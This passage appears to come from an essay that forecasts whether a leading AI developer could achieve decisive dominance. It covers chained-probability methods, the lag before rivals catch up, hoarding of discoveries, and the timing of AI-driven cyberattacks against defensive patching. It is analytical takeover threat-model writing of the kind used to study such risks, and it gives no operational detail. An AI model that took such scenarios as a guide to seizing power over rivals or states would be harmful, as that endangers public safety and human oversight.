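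The blogger had anticipated the first objection and answered that each figure already assumed the earlier stages had gone wrong. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of believing a story with many steps without multiplying the steps' probabilities.

Kaufman had estimated the probability that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. He made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, and could see only one realistic route to revival. He accepted that people struggle to imagine a surprising stage as vividly as if it had happened, and thought they should trust such estimates less for that reason. But he defended the method because businesses routinely multiply the rates at each step between seeing a product and buying it, which he thought worked much better than guessing the overall rate.

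All three objections apply to the worked forecast. The 30 percent chance of acting is easy to misjudge because it applies to a world in which the leader could already win. The calculation leaves out mergers. And 50 and 30 percent are middling numbers of the kind people choose when they do not know. The decision to act could be split into four steps, such as recognising the opportunity, agreeing to use it, getting orders through the government and keeping the plan secret. Giving each step a 50 percent chance would cut the forecast from 19 to 4 percent without any new information. Listing many ways to win can just as easily make a forecast too high, since six independent ways with a 10 percent chance each give 47 percent.

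A forecaster who refuses to multiply still faces these problems. Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, argues that anyone who imagines how a war or an epidemic would unfold is using a model, usually one with hidden assumptions and untested consistency. He can therefore ask critics who want his model validated to validate their own. A written model also lets people vary the inputs widely and find where the result changes, which he sees no way to do with a model in someone's head.

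This is a good reply to people who prefer intuition, but it does not show that the written forecast is accurate. Somebody who feels that a single winner is unlikely has also left out mergers, or included them without noticing. When the forecast is written down, a critic can point to the omission and add a number for it. Epstein also distinguishes explanation from prediction, using the example that plate tectonics explains earthquakes but does not let us predict when the next one will come. The worked forecast is more useful for showing which assumptions the probability depends on than for estimating the probability itself.

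### Observations that would change the inputs

One of Epstein's reasons for building models is to learn what data to collect. The first thing to measure here is how much of the leader's progress comes from its own unpublished discoveries. In the example, the leader has even odds of being able to win when the lag is 20 days, the difference between the attack and defence times. If the lag equals that share of progress multiplied by the time a secret lasts, and secrets last a year, a share of about 5.5 percent gives a 20-day lag. Kokotajlo's guess of 30 percent would give about 110 days, close to the hoarding case. Outsiders could look for signs that leading companies publish less, or that rivals keep independently finding what the leader kept secret. Records of which improvements went into a new model, and where each came from, would be much better evidence.

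The time rivals take to match a release is easier to measure. If research becomes twice as fast, this lag should fall from 120 days to about 60 when discoveries spread and stay near 120 when they are hoarded. With the same proportional uncertainty as before, a measured lag of 65 days would be about five times as likely if discoveries spread. It would lower the forecaster's estimate of the probability of hoarding from 50 to 17 percent, and the forecast to 11 percent. A measured lag of 120 days would raise the probability of hoarding to about 98 percent and the forecast to 29 percent.

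However, a short lag does not prove that secrets are leaking. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) notes that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Cheaper hardware would help a follower even if no secrets leaked. The measurement also works only while the leader releases its best models.

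The attack and defence times can usefully be judged by comparing how quickly AI can turn a newly found flaw into a working attack with how quickly organisations install the repair. If defence took 30 days instead of 10, the forecast would rise to about 27 percent. Even an instant defence would lower it only to about 15 percent, because in the model the follower cannot begin its defence until its own takeoff has ended. Defences that a state prepares before then could help much more, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest using AI to repair flaws automatically. Exercises that measure how long it takes to disable a whole network and keep it disabled would be better evidence of the attack time than records of single break-ins.
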